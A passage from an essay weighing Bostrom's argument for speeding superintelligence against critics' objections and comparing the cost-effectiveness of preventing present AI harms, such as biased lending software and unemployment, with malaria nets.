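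The promise of 1,400 years also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If only 1% of people got it and the rest lived as long as people do now, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 25%. Bostrom says it would be reasonable to wait much longer for superintelligence if ordinary medicine could slow ageing without it, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

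In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objects that a failed launch could do worse than kill people. If the powerful made AI obey only them, they could keep everyone else in servitude, and life extension would make that far worse. Suppose servitude lasted 1,400 years and each year were slightly worse than not existing, at −0.1 on a scale where a normal year counts as 1. Each person would lose 180 years' worth of wellbeing compared with living out their normal 40 years, whereas they would lose only 40 if they were killed at the launch.

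Other critics reject the decision to leave out future people. Jan Kulveit says ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that concern for the young favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. That does not answer people who want humanity itself to continue. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objects that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom says he does not, all things considered, hold the view that only present people count, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

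In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom's risk-averse version uses a value from health economics, but people may be far more cautious about a gamble with everyone's life.

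Even a small concern for later generations changes the result. One commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future people, which reduced it from 1,120 years to 1,008. With a 20% risk that research cut by a tenth each year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years.

Safety research keeps its value for a donor who counts only people alive today. Faster research makes a launch on any given date less risky, and this helps her whether the best delay is long or short. She has much less reason than a longtermist to fund campaigns for a long pause, and more reason to fund tests that could show when a system is safe enough to deploy.

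### Which present harms could come first

If the chance of extinction from AI over the next ten years is 0.1%, the expected loss is 800,000 lives a year. The harms recorded in the AI Incident Database total far less than that, though it misses harms that nobody reports. If AI's present harms were equivalent to 10,000 deaths a year, they would exceed the expected loss from extinction only if the risk of extinction over the decade were below one in 80,000.

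However, a smaller harm can still deserve the next grant. A donor who uses nets as her standard would want a $10 million project to produce at least 190,000 healthy years, or something people value as much. Suppose lending software wrongly refuses a million people, and each refusal is as bad as losing a week of healthy life. The refusals would then be as bad as losing about 19,000 healthy years, so a $10 million project that prevented all of them would be about a tenth as good as nets.

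Preventing fraud also compares poorly with distributing malaria nets. A government would be satisfied with a programme that prevents four dollars of fraud for every dollar it spends, but nets return 1,750 times their cost if a life is valued at $7 million. An anti-fraud project could come closer if it protected very poor people, to whom a small loss matters much more.

Mass unemployment is a stronger candidate. If automation made 500 million people 10% worse off for ten years, the loss would equal 500 million healthy years. At a 20% chance, the expected loss is 100 million years, and a $10 million project would do as much good as the same money spent on nets if it prevented about 1/500 of that loss. Research that led several governments to improve their unemployment benefits might achieve that. AI surveillance could also qualify if it helped harsh governments keep control of hundreds of millions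 of people, but a foreign donor may have little power to stop them.

These figures are invented, and a donor would need evidence for each of them before ranking a present harm above AI catastrophe. Researchers would have to find out how many people a system harms, how badly and for how long, and how those people would have fared without it. A bank that stops using biased software, for example, may go back to biased loan officers. Researchers would also need to know how much of the harm an audit, a law or a lawsuit prevents, and at what cost.

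Much of this can be measured, unlike a grant's effect on extinction risk. If a country introduced compulsory audits in some regions before others, researchers could compare the loans people received in each. A similar trial could test medical software. Suppose a faulty diagnostic tool used in poor countries caused 5,000 deaths a year, and a $10 million testing programme prevented half of one year's deaths. The programme would save a life for $4,000, the same as nets, or for less if the improvement lasted a second year.
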